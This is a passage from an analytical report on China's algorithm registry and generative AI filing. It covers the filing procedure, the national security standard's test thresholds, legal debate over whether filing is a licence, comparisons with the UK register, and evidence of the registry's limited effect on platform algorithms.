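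Some companies give more detail. *夸克智能服务算法及模型备案公示说明*, a notice to users of Alibaba's search app Quark, describes a health assistant that starts when someone searches for a medical term. The algorithm interprets the question, drafts an answer with a large language model, filters the text for safety and uses retrieved evidence to improve accuracy. The notice also explains that Quark may train its model on users' questions after removing identifying details, and how users can object. These details are useful to a patient, but the notice doesn't include an error rate.

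Companies do not hand over source code when they file, and neither the manual nor Article 24 requires them to. Sheehan and Du corrected an early belief that the registry gave the state direct access to algorithms. The state can still demand more during an inspection, because Article 28 requires providers to supply necessary technical and data support. Article 29 requires officials to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

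Liu Tianlong complains that companies largely choose what the public sees, because the provisions do not specify what must be published. He proposes listing the secrets that companies may withhold and grading other disclosure by risk. But he would also let firms use explainable algorithms they developed themselves without filing or disclosing them. Since most large platforms develop their own algorithms, this exemption could leave the most important systems out of the registry.

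### How did technical supporters come in?

When Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules extended the filing duty to technical supporters, the CAC's system added a separate route for them. The CAC's own blockchain rules were a precedent, since Article 2 counts anyone who gives a blockchain provider technical support as a provider. The CAC's January 2022 draft on deep synthesis did the same. The extension of the duty to suppliers can therefore be explained without scholarly influence.

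A company can hold both roles. Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for its business products, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the filing process.

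Deep synthesis overlaps with the "generating and synthesising" type of recommendation algorithm, which could have confused companies, but Han Kun points out that the filing system has a single option for both, "generating and synthesising (deep synthesis)". The law firm Guantao explains in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* that officials still publish these filings separately because of where regulation of the technology is heading.

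### Why is there a second filing for generative AI?

Although Article 17 of the generative AI measures mentions only a security assessment and algorithm filing, Bit Wise's interviewees described a "dual" system (双备案制), in which a company completes algorithm filing and then a separate filing for its large model. They called algorithm filing fairly easy and largely a formality. In the model filing, officials tested the model, sometimes several times.

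The new procedure grew out of the security assessment. When the measures took effect in August 2023, Han Kun could find no detailed guidance on how to assess a generative AI service. Assessments run by three authorities might apply. The CAC had one, the police received reports under the 2018 rules through a different website, and the industry ministry assessed new telecoms services under technical standards. Some lawyers spoke of "security assessment 2.0". By mid-2024, according to Bit Wise, the CAC alone was in charge, and companies had settled on the name "large model filing". One lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had started first and formal law-making might follow.

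To file a generative AI service, a company applies to the cyberspace office of its province. It submits a self-assessment, its service agreement, its data labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions, and creates test accounts so that officials can question the model before release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC hired outside agencies to do the questioning, and all the insiders expected the tests to focus on the content of the answers. If the answers are unacceptable, the company adjusts the model and tries again. The provincial office passes the file to the national CAC, which makes the final decision.

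Bit Wise's interviewees disagreed on whether companies or the CAC started the process, and on whether provincial offices tested models themselves or only forwarded documents. The author suspects that practices differed by province. Procedures were changing from month to month, so the interviews are most reliable as evidence about the first half of 2024.

### What does the security standard require?

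Officials needed a common measure for these tests. In October 2023 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a draft, which Sheehan describes as allowing less than 4 per cent objectionable content in each training dataset. In February 2024 the committee issued a technical document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*. Jia calls it the first time a national body had specified what an assessment of AI security should examine. A revised version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its main thresholds are:

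| What the provider tests | Minimum size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | – | Reject the source if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by keywords or classifying software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
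| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The standard sorts unacceptable content into 31 risks in five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for the type of service. The last two rows are in tension. A developer can make a model safer by teaching it to refuse anything sensitive, but a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail because the questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

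The sample of training data gives a good estimate of the overall rate of unacceptable material but can easily miss rare items. If 2 per cent of a large dataset is unacceptable, a random sample of 4,000 items will usually give a figure within half a percentage point of that. But if one item in 10,000 contains, say, instructions for a weapon, the sample has about a two-in-three chance of missing them all. The keyword check covers more data but finds only material that matches its keywords.

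The T in the standard's number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. Jia noted that the 2024 document was not binding either, and hoped regulators would treat it as a starting point for learning rather than a rigid frame. Jia also asked how its three possible results ("meets", "does not meet" and "not applicable") should connect with filing. In practice, providers have to report their results when they file, which gives the voluntary standard much of the force of a compulsory one.

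### Before launch or after?

Algorithm filing and generative AI service filing are different procedures. For algorithm filing, the 2021 text lets a company launch a service and then file within ten working days. Bit Wise interprets this limit as a sign that the drafters imagined a simple registration after launch. Many accounts describe approval before release because generative AI service filing involves tests before release, though no article of the measures sets a date for this filing. Sheehan treats the two as stages of one registry, which is a fair account of its history but makes the texts seem to contradict the practice.

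Intermediaries such as app stores have also pushed developers to file their algorithms. Han Kun reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, and referred them to the deep synthesis rules. Those rules require a filing with the CAC but not these licences. Guantao identifies the store as Apple's and reports that the missing filings may have been a reason for the removal. A developer that depends on an app store therefore has good reason to file early, whatever deadline Article 24 sets. Han Kun also expected banks, telecoms companies and hospitals to require filing from their suppliers.

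### An example: a chatbot and an app built on it

Suppose Lotus Lake, an invented company in Hangzhou, has trained its own language model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public from 1 June. It also plans to sell other firms access to the model.

Under the 2021 provisions alone, Lotus Lake could open the chatbot on 1 June and file its algorithm by mid-June. In practice, it starts the filing process the previous autumn. It files the algorithm twice, as a service provider for the chatbot and as a technical supporter for the model it sells. It receives its filing numbers after two or three months and a request for corrections.

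Meanwhile it prepares the generative AI service filing. Its staff check 4,000 items of training data and reject 60, so 98.5 per cent pass. They ask the model 1,000 test questions and find 870 of its answers (87 per cent) acceptable, which is too few. The engineers train the model to be more careful. In the next test 930 answers are acceptable, but the model now refuses 40 (8 per cent) of the 500 questions that it should answer. After another adjustment it refuses only 20, and the other scores hold.

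Lotus Lake then sends its documents and test accounts to the Zhejiang cyberspace office. Officials object to a few of the chatbot's answers, so the company retrains the model and waits again. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the chatbot can launch with its filing number displayed. If this takes until August, the company will have missed its launch date, although no article in the three rules required it to wait.

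Little Boat, an invented firm in Guangzhou, then builds an app that helps pupils write essays. The app sends each request to Lotus Lake's model without changing the model, which the CAC has already tested. Under the Guangzhou guide, Little Boat therefore only has to register the app and does not repeat the full procedure. It must still make its own algorithm filing if the app meets the public-opinion test, because Lotus Lake's filings do not cover Little Boat's service.

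If Little Boat retrains Lotus Lake's model on thousands of school essays, it is no longer just calling a filed model and will probably have to complete the full filing. Little Boat cannot register the app if it connects it to a foreign model that nobody has filed in China.

### Is it a record or a licence?

The Administrative Licensing Law defines a licence as permission for a specific activity, which an authority grants after reviewing an application. A procedure called filing can therefore still be a licence, and Wang Youhai lists "licensing in the form of filing" among the common abuses of filing in Chinese administration. Whether algorithm filing is a licence matters because the CAC cannot create a licence by departmental rule, and because companies have stronger rights against a licensing authority.

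Liu Tianlong sorts the scholarly views of algorithm filing into four:

- **Licence.** Officials have to confirm the filing, and an algorithm without one cannot enter the market.
- **Confirmation.** The filing does not give the company any new right, but the state officially recognises that the company has met the requirements, and others can rely on this.
- **Notification.** The company tells the state what it is doing, and officials must accept complete papers. The company remains responsible for any harm.
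- **Factual act.** Officials collect and store information. The filing has no legal effect of its own, though they may use it later to inspect or punish.

Liu Tianlong chooses the last. He argues that a licence would hinder new technology, that officials check only the form of the papers, and that mere notification would leave out the supervisory purpose. His reading fits Article 25, which requires only that the papers be complete. But he then recommends strict review and "hard approval" before launch, because action after the fact might come too late. A filing that a company must pass before it can operate is a licence under the definition he used to reject that label. He also cites Articles 24 and 25 as the basis for review before launch, although Article 24 gives companies ten days to file after the service starts.

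Wang, writing about filing in general, treats it as a distinct kind of administrative act, not a factual act, though its legal form is not yet settled. Its core is a duty to give the regulator information, and it does not forbid the activity in the meantime. This describes algorithm filing well. Wang's view also avoids a practical drawback of Liu Tianlong's, under which a company whose filing had stalled might be unable to challenge the delay in court. Chinese courts do not hear complaints about official acts that have no real effect on a person's rights.

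*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), from the social-science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, proposes that officials act more like recorders. They would have to receive the papers, review the procedure and tell companies what is missing, with different standards of review for different classes of algorithm. They would continue to supervise companies through remote checks, random inspections and credit ratings. Companies could also file by promising to meet published conditions. This approach would suit algorithm filing, but it leaves unclear how to handle a chatbot that officials want to test with questions before its public release.

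Writers in English are similarly divided. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang with Sheehan. Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many AI firms need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan concludes that regulators made the procedure more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan on large public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the lighter procedures, such as the registration that Little Boat would use.

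Algorithm filing appears to be a record that companies have commercial reasons to complete early. Generative AI service filing meets the statutory definition of a licence, since a company applies, officials review the substance, and the service can't launch without their consent. The best argument against calling it a licence is that no company formally fails. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company adjusts its model and tries again, possibly for a long time.

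This is worse for the company than a refusal, because while it is still adjusting its model it has no decision to challenge. A licensing authority normally has to decide within twenty working days, give written reasons if it refuses, and tell the applicant how to appeal. The company could argue that Article 17 of the measures applies the thirty-day limit from the 2021 provisions, but few firms would want to argue with the regulator whose approval they need.

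One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filing applications and considering full review only for riskier models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' costs. Scholars have proposed a firmer legal basis for filing. Article 53 of their 2024 draft AI law, which Liu Tianlong quotes, would require providers of "key" AI to file within seven working days of learning that the state had designated them. Officials would then have thirty working days to record the filing or ask for more material. Article 53 does not mention testing models before release, the part of the present system that most needs a statute.

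## What has the registry achieved as a means of oversight?

The registry has given Chinese regulators a long list of who offers which algorithms to the public. For chatbots, it led to a second procedure in which officials test the product with questions before release and can make the company change it. There is much less evidence that filing has changed recommendation feeds, prices or delivery deadlines. People outside government have learned little from the registry about any single algorithm.

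### Does the state know who runs what?

Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, made the fullest count. They compared the Chinese and British registers by reading the rules and filing instructions in both countries and analysing the published entries. They wanted to describe how the registers are designed and deliberately did not judge whether they work. By November 2025 they found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the Chinese algorithm registry. The CAC (国家网信办) keeps separate totals for generative AI:

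| List | Total | What one entry stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filings, November 2025 | 5,822 | One algorithm, filed by one organisation in one role |
| – providers of generative AI | about 3,900 (67.3%) | A tool for the public |
| – technical supporters of generative AI | about 1,160 (20.0%) | A tool for other firms' services |
| – all other types | about 740 (12.7%) | Recommendation, search, filtering, ranking or dispatch |
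| Generative AI services filed, 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | A service the CAC has accepted |
| Applications registered, 31 October 2026 | 955 | An app or function that calls a filed model |

The totals overlap, so adding them would count some products several times. Baidu's ERNIE model has two entries in the algorithm registry alone, and a public chatbot normally needs the generative AI filing as well. The figures are also almost a year apart, and the CAC's are cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed. Despite its name, the largest category that Pi and colleagues found, "generative AI service provider", consists of algorithm filings. That is why it had about 3,900 entries, even though the CAC had accepted only 1,245 services under the generative AI procedure almost a year later.

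Generative AI accounts for most of the registry's growth. The first list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms. Zhang Nan, Yan Tao and Zhang Teng counted 303 published filings under the first rule by the end of 2023. The CAC had accepted 190 generative models by August 2024, according to Bit Wise. In September and October 2026 it accepted 133 services, including three that run on a phone and one that imitates human companionship.

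About 76 per cent of the organisations had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had filed 33, ByteDance 23, Baidu 19, SenseTime 16 and Xiaobing, a chatbot company that began at Microsoft, 14. Together these five account for less than 2 per cent of the entries, although more than a billion people use Tencent's WeChat. The number of filings is therefore a poor guide to influence. DeepSeek had only two, the first of which appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. The CAC had an early record of the company, but no one could have predicted its rise from a list of names and purposes.

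The registry gives officials more information than they publish. A company must report its product's monthly active users, how users reach each algorithm, the controls for personalisation and the protections for minors. It must also name a person responsible for the algorithm and supply that person's identity document and proof of employment, so officials know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

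They have no reliable count of the companies that should have filed but did not. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45 per cent had completed the filing. Bit Wise points out that academic institutes had developed 60 of the models and may never have planned to release them. Even if none of those 60 had filed, about 44 per cent of the others had not, though some of their developers may have been waiting for approval or selling only to businesses.

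The filing duty falls on companies, so the registry also leaves out much of the state's use of algorithms. The faulty traffic cameras that Hao Zhibin described would not appear in it.

### Does anyone check what companies file?

For algorithm filing, officials only have to confirm that the paperwork is complete, and they may not have been able to do much more in the early days. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees explained their algorithms to the CAC with "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". A regulator that needs metaphors to follow an algorithm is unlikely to notice when a company leaves out something important, though one meeting is weak evidence and engineers often talk to laypeople this way.

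When the first list came out, Zhai Wei, a competition lawyer at East China University of Political Science and Law, said the CAC asked for only basic information but might seek more when investigating a suspected violation (Taipei Times, 2022).

The CAC has since made its questions more specific. Pi and colleagues found seven templates for the security self-assessment, one for each type of algorithm. Those for recommendation and ranking mainly cover bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those for generative AI cover national security, misinformation and harmful output. This suggests that someone at the CAC understands how the risks differ. It does not show that officials test the answers, and Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify submissions or whether they have enough staff to do so.

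Zhang Nan and colleagues, including Yan Tao, an official at the cyberspace office of Shanxi province, were more sceptical. They saw three obstacles to checking a recommendation algorithm on the basis of its filing. Officials may be unable to tell from the code whether the algorithm recommends what the company says it does. Platforms adjust their algorithms constantly, so a filing soon goes out of date. Regulators also do not have millions of real users on whom to test the system.

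The first obstacle wrongly assumes that companies hand over their code. Correcting this strengthens their case, because a regulator who cannot judge an algorithm from its code can hardly judge it from a description. They also thought that filing had most of its effect before a service became established, although the harm comes from what the algorithm recommends every day.

Generative AI is easier to check because an official can type a question and read the answer without knowing how the model works. According to Bit Wise's sources, the CAC also appears to stay in contact with companies after launch, much as it does with online platforms. The main limit is probably time, since in September and October 2026 the CAC accepted more than two generative services a day and local offices registered another 224 applications. The tests probably concentrate on forbidden content, so passing them shows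 that a model avoids certain subjects but is much weaker evidence that it gives patients good medical advice.

### Do companies change what their algorithms do?

Meituan's entry on the first list is a good test of the registry as oversight, because the company's delivery deadlines had caused a public outcry two years earlier. According to the Taipei Times' summary, Meituan said that its algorithms dispatch orders efficiently based on riders' downtime and route. Eleven months earlier, without a registry, the company had already told the public more than this.

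Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) describes that disclosure. Meituan explained that its system makes four estimates of the arrival time and uses the longest. A machine-learning model makes the first from the details of the order and local supply and demand. The other three, which the company calls "protection times", are based on the city's geography and traffic, how long each step of a delivery usually takes, and distance. Meituan also promised riders extra time in bad weather and holiday rushes. It said it published this information because of guidelines that seven agencies had issued that July and because the public was curious.

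Ele.me made a more important change later. When a system estimates delivery times from past orders, fast trips by riders who ran red lights shorten the estimate for everyone, which pushes more riders to run red lights. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) reported in *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), a reply to a city legislator, that Ele.me had removed from its data any orders with implausibly short times or traffic violations and had replaced the exact deadline with a time window. This addresses the cause that Sun Ping's research on riders had identified. The regulator credited a campaign on platform algorithms that the central cyberspace office and three other agencies began in late 2024.

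Officials took the same approach the following year. According to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), several city departments pressed the three large delivery platforms to improve their algorithms for safety, pay and working hours, using a recommended national standard. The reply also describes how Meituan scores its riders on safety and gives those with low scores fewer orders or requires them to take a training course. This may reduce accidents, but it holds riders responsible for risks that the delivery deadlines helped to create.

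In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithm practices for platforms that offer everyday services such as food delivery, taxis and travel. The platforms inspected themselves, according to MLex's *Meituan, Didi, Alibaba platforms revamp algorithms under CAC campaign* (2026). By May, 14 of them had adopted 63 measures and made 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Meituan announced 13 measures on transparency, order allocation and overtime, and the travel site Qunar set up a team to stop price discrimination against regular customers. In August the delivery companies agreed to further steps after talks in Beijing with couriers, academics and lawmakers, according to MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026).

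These changes deal with some of the harms Chinese scholars had written about most, but none of the accounts traces the changes to a filing. Officials could have identified Meituan without the registry, though it may have helped them ask better questions.

Companies have adjusted their wording. Hema, Alibaba's grocery chain, publishes a notice about its delivery algorithm and promises never to aim for the shortest time or the "strictest algorithm", a phrase from the July 2021 guidelines. It also promises easier orders for new riders and more time in bad weather. The notice is evidence that Hema wrote it with the guidelines in mind, but confirming that riders get the extra time would require accounts from the riders themselves.

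Filing has a firmer effect on generative AI, where a company has to retrain a model if officials reject its answers. App stores add to the pressure because an unfiled app may not reach users. In November 2026 Apple added a compliance page for apps in mainland China that offer chatbots, image or video generation, or voice and face editing. Developers must provide the information when they submit new apps and by 31 January 2027 for existing ones, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Those who use another company's technology may also have to show an agreement with that company. Apple's requirement makes developers file, but it doesn't show how their apps behave because Apple checks documents rather than models.

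### Does a filing ever lead to a penalty?

The government intended the registry to lead to penalties. In September 2021, nine agencies issued guidance on algorithms that called for severe punishment of violations officials discovered during filing and other work. No published penalty is known to have started with a violation discovered during filing.

By early September 2026, cyberspace offices running a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items, acted against over 49,000 accounts and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. The CAC's published examples include accounts that used face and voice swaps to impersonate public figures, and sites whose AI characters had sexual pictures or dialogue. Anyone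 who opened the page could see these offences, so an inspector did not need a filing. Xinhua does not report how officials found the offenders or how many of the sites and apps had filed, so its figures do not show whether the registry helped.

By contrast, Pi and colleagues write that companies that don't file can face a blocked launch, removal from app stores, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability. Some apps have been removed from stores. But these penalties punish companies for not filing, and they would work equally well if nobody read the filings.

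Pi and colleagues mention a proposal to link registers to incident reports, so that a regulator who learns of harm can trace it to a particular system. The Chinese registry is well suited to this, since each filing has a number and a named person responsible for it. With such a link, officials who received a complaint about a chatbot could find its self-assessment and compare the risks the company had described with what happened.

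### What can the public learn?

When the first list appeared, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China knew of no other country with a public list like it (McGregor, 2022, *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*). The lists have not become much more useful since.

The CAC publishes the algorithm lists in batches of Word files, which readers have to download and combine. The entries are brief. Alibaba's map app Amap gives users a fuller notice, with separate filing numbers for its personalised recommendations and its search function. The notice gives the purpose of the recommendations as showing points of interest on the map, which users could have guessed. Its most useful part is the instruction for switching personalisation off. Users of generative AI get a little more information, because an app has to display the name and filing number of the model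 behind it.

Sheehan and Du compared the filings with model cards, short documents in which some developers describe an AI model's uses and limits. Many model cards compare a model's performance across different groups of people, so outsiders can look for bias. The Chinese lists include no such comparison, and Sheehan and Du conclude that the government has kept the job of judging bias for itself.

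Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, by contrast, public bodies describe the algorithms they use to make decisions about people or to deal with the public. The scheme was voluntary from 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024.

| | China's algorithm registry | UK register |
|---|---|---|
| Whose algorithms | Companies' services that can sway public opinion | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
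| Entries in 2025 | 5,822 | About 80 |
| What the public sees | Names, type, purpose and a short description | Purpose, data, operation, risks and safeguards |
| How to search | Download Word files | Online search by organisation, function, region and stage of use |
| Official check | Papers complete; real depth unknown | None |
| Penalty for not filing | Warnings, fines and removal from app stores | None |

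British records contain far more detail than Chinese ones, but nobody makes public bodies keep them up to date. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces registered a tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. The record lists the tool's data sources and 46 risk factors, and states that an impact assessment will be done before the tool goes into use. By 2025 the police had not updated the record, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. A House of Lords committee had already warned in 2022 that the register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing entries. Campaigners have still used the records to question how the government uses algorithms, which would not be possible with Chinese entries.

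The British and Chinese registers barely overlap in subject. The British one lets citizens look up software that ministries use, but not social network feeds. Chinese citizens can find those feeds in their register, which seldom includes software that officials use. Pi and colleagues call the Chinese system pre-market approval, a description that fits public chatbots better than recommendation feeds.

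They also argue that even a register of poor entries can be useful, because together the entries show who is building what. Their own paper is good evidence for this, since they worked out the structure of an industry from Word files. But knowing that 3,787 organisations have filed doesn't help someone who thinks a particular algorithm has treated them unfairly.

### Several filings for one app, and subsidies for filing

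One app may need a filing for each of its algorithms as well as the generative AI filing. Large companies have compliance departments to handle this. The engineer Cheng Ying wrote in 2024 that small AI firms generally knew little about the rules, and that treating all firms alike could therefore give large ones an advantage. Companies had also complained that the assessment of large models overlapped with ethics review. The ethics measures of 2026 removed part of that overlap.

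Some local governments pay companies to file. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. That is ten times the maximum fine for not filing, which is 100,000 yuan.

The subsidies are a cheap way to get small companies into the registry, and Pi and colleagues regard them as a form of industrial policy. But they make the totals harder to interpret, because some companies may have filed mainly for the money. A company paid for each algorithm might also be tempted to split one system into several. Such splitting seems uncommon, since three-quarters of the organisations have filed only once, though related companies could each file separately.

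### Testing platforms from the outside

Zhang Nan and colleagues proposed that a regulator could get around the weaknesses of filing by recording what algorithms show people and ignoring what companies say about them. They tried this on two news apps and two short-video apps, which they identify only by letters. They registered seven new phone numbers to simulate seven users. Five users each had a single interest: celebrities, food, military affairs, history or strange stories. They liked, saved or commented on items about their subject and ignored everything else. The other two only scrolled, as a control. From 21 to 26 February 2022, each user opened each app ten times and looked at the first 30 items each time, for a total of 8,400.

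The news app J learned users' interests quickly. It showed the military enthusiast 3 military items out of 30 at the first login, 19 at the third and 29 at the ninth, while the control users continued to get a mixture. J also favoured strange stories, which made up 96 of the 300 items it showed the celebrity fan, even though that user never responded to any of them. The other news app, T, chose items based on the phone rather than the account, so different accounts on one phone saw much the same things. The companies' published descriptions would hardly have revealed any of this.

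The researchers overstated their evidence for an information cocoon. They report that at the last three logins more than 90 per cent of the items on J and on one of the video apps matched the user's interest, against about 60 per cent on the other video app. But their table for J gives an average of about 80 per cent for those logins, and only 57 per cent for the celebrity fan. Few real people are as single-minded as these users. Because each interest had only one user, some of the differences between apps may be due to chance, and the researchers accept that a proper evaluation would need far more accounts and more time.

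One proposal is for regulators to obtain large numbers of phone numbers from the telecoms companies and run a pool of artificial users. Regulators could use them to check whether the off switch required by Article 17 works and what an app shows in its mode for minors. The 2022 experiment could not test the off switch because it ended three days before the provisions took effect. Regulators can run artificial users without the company's help and before anyone has suffered harm.

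Testing with artificial users has drawbacks too. A platform that recognised them could show them a harmless selection. Zhang Nan and colleagues would also use them to look for outside interference in sensitive debates, and would let regulators change what platforms recommend when they judged it necessary. The method could therefore be used for censorship as easily as for consumer protection. But unlike the registry, it does not depend on the state, since three authors were able to use it with seven phone numbers. They see it as a complement to examining how the algorithms work internally, and the registry could help by listing what to test.

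### Who should have to file?

Scholars who want to reform the system have mostly tried to narrow the duty to file. The two rival drafts of a national AI law, neither of which the legislature has adopted, do this in different ways. The Model Law 2.0 from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which Zhou Hui described in the 2024 symposium on AI legislation, would require licences for activities on a "negative list" and filing above a user threshold. Companies that only do research would not have to file. Zhou reasons that vague risk categories make it hard for companies to plan, whereas with a list they can see which activities need a licence. The draft would also create a single national AI authority, because several agencies now supervise the same companies.

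Zhang Linghan presented the other draft, from seven universities. It focuses on "key" AI, which covers systems in critical infrastructure, systems that greatly affect a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Their developers and providers would have stricter duties to assess and disclose risks and to prepare for emergencies. Research and free open-source AI would be exempt, and officials would revise the categories as the technology changed.

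Both drafts would give the system the statutory basis it now lacks and spare many of the organisations that have filed only one algorithm. Under Zhou's user threshold, however, officials would not hear of a company with a very strong model but few users until it became popular. The capability test in Zhang's draft would catch such a company earlier, but officials would need a reliable way to measure capability. Cheng Ying more modestly suggested keeping small firms in the system but giving them a simpler procedure with fewer items to report. Liu Tianlong was more concerned with what happens after filing and listed the lack of a proper mechanism for publishing information among the registry's main faults.

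### Was the registry meant to work at once?

The best defence of the registry is that a state has to learn about algorithms before it can control them. Sheehan and Du argued this in December 2022, when the lists were new and plainly thin. Before the registry, they wrote, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a bare list shows where information is missing and gives the CAC a basis for demanding more. They compared the registry with China's early internet controls, which outsiders dismissed as clumsy and futile until officials had learned enough to tighten them.

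Much of this has come true for generative AI. The CAC has since added the tests for chatbots and, in 2025, made labelling of AI content part of the filing. By 2024, Sheehan was calling the registry a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance. Pi and colleagues also see it as infrastructure to which the state can keep adding duties without starting again. They contrast this with the British register, whose scope has hardly changed.

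The CAC has gained the most ability in controlling content, which it already knew best. Officials have relied on campaigns, guidelines and meetings with companies to deal with riders' deadlines and unfair prices. The defence is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can describe any weakness as an early stage. A fairer test is whether officials have ever used a company's filing to make it change an algorithm already in use. No such case is known for recommendation algorithms, the type for which the CAC created the registry, although the provisions have been in force since March 2022.
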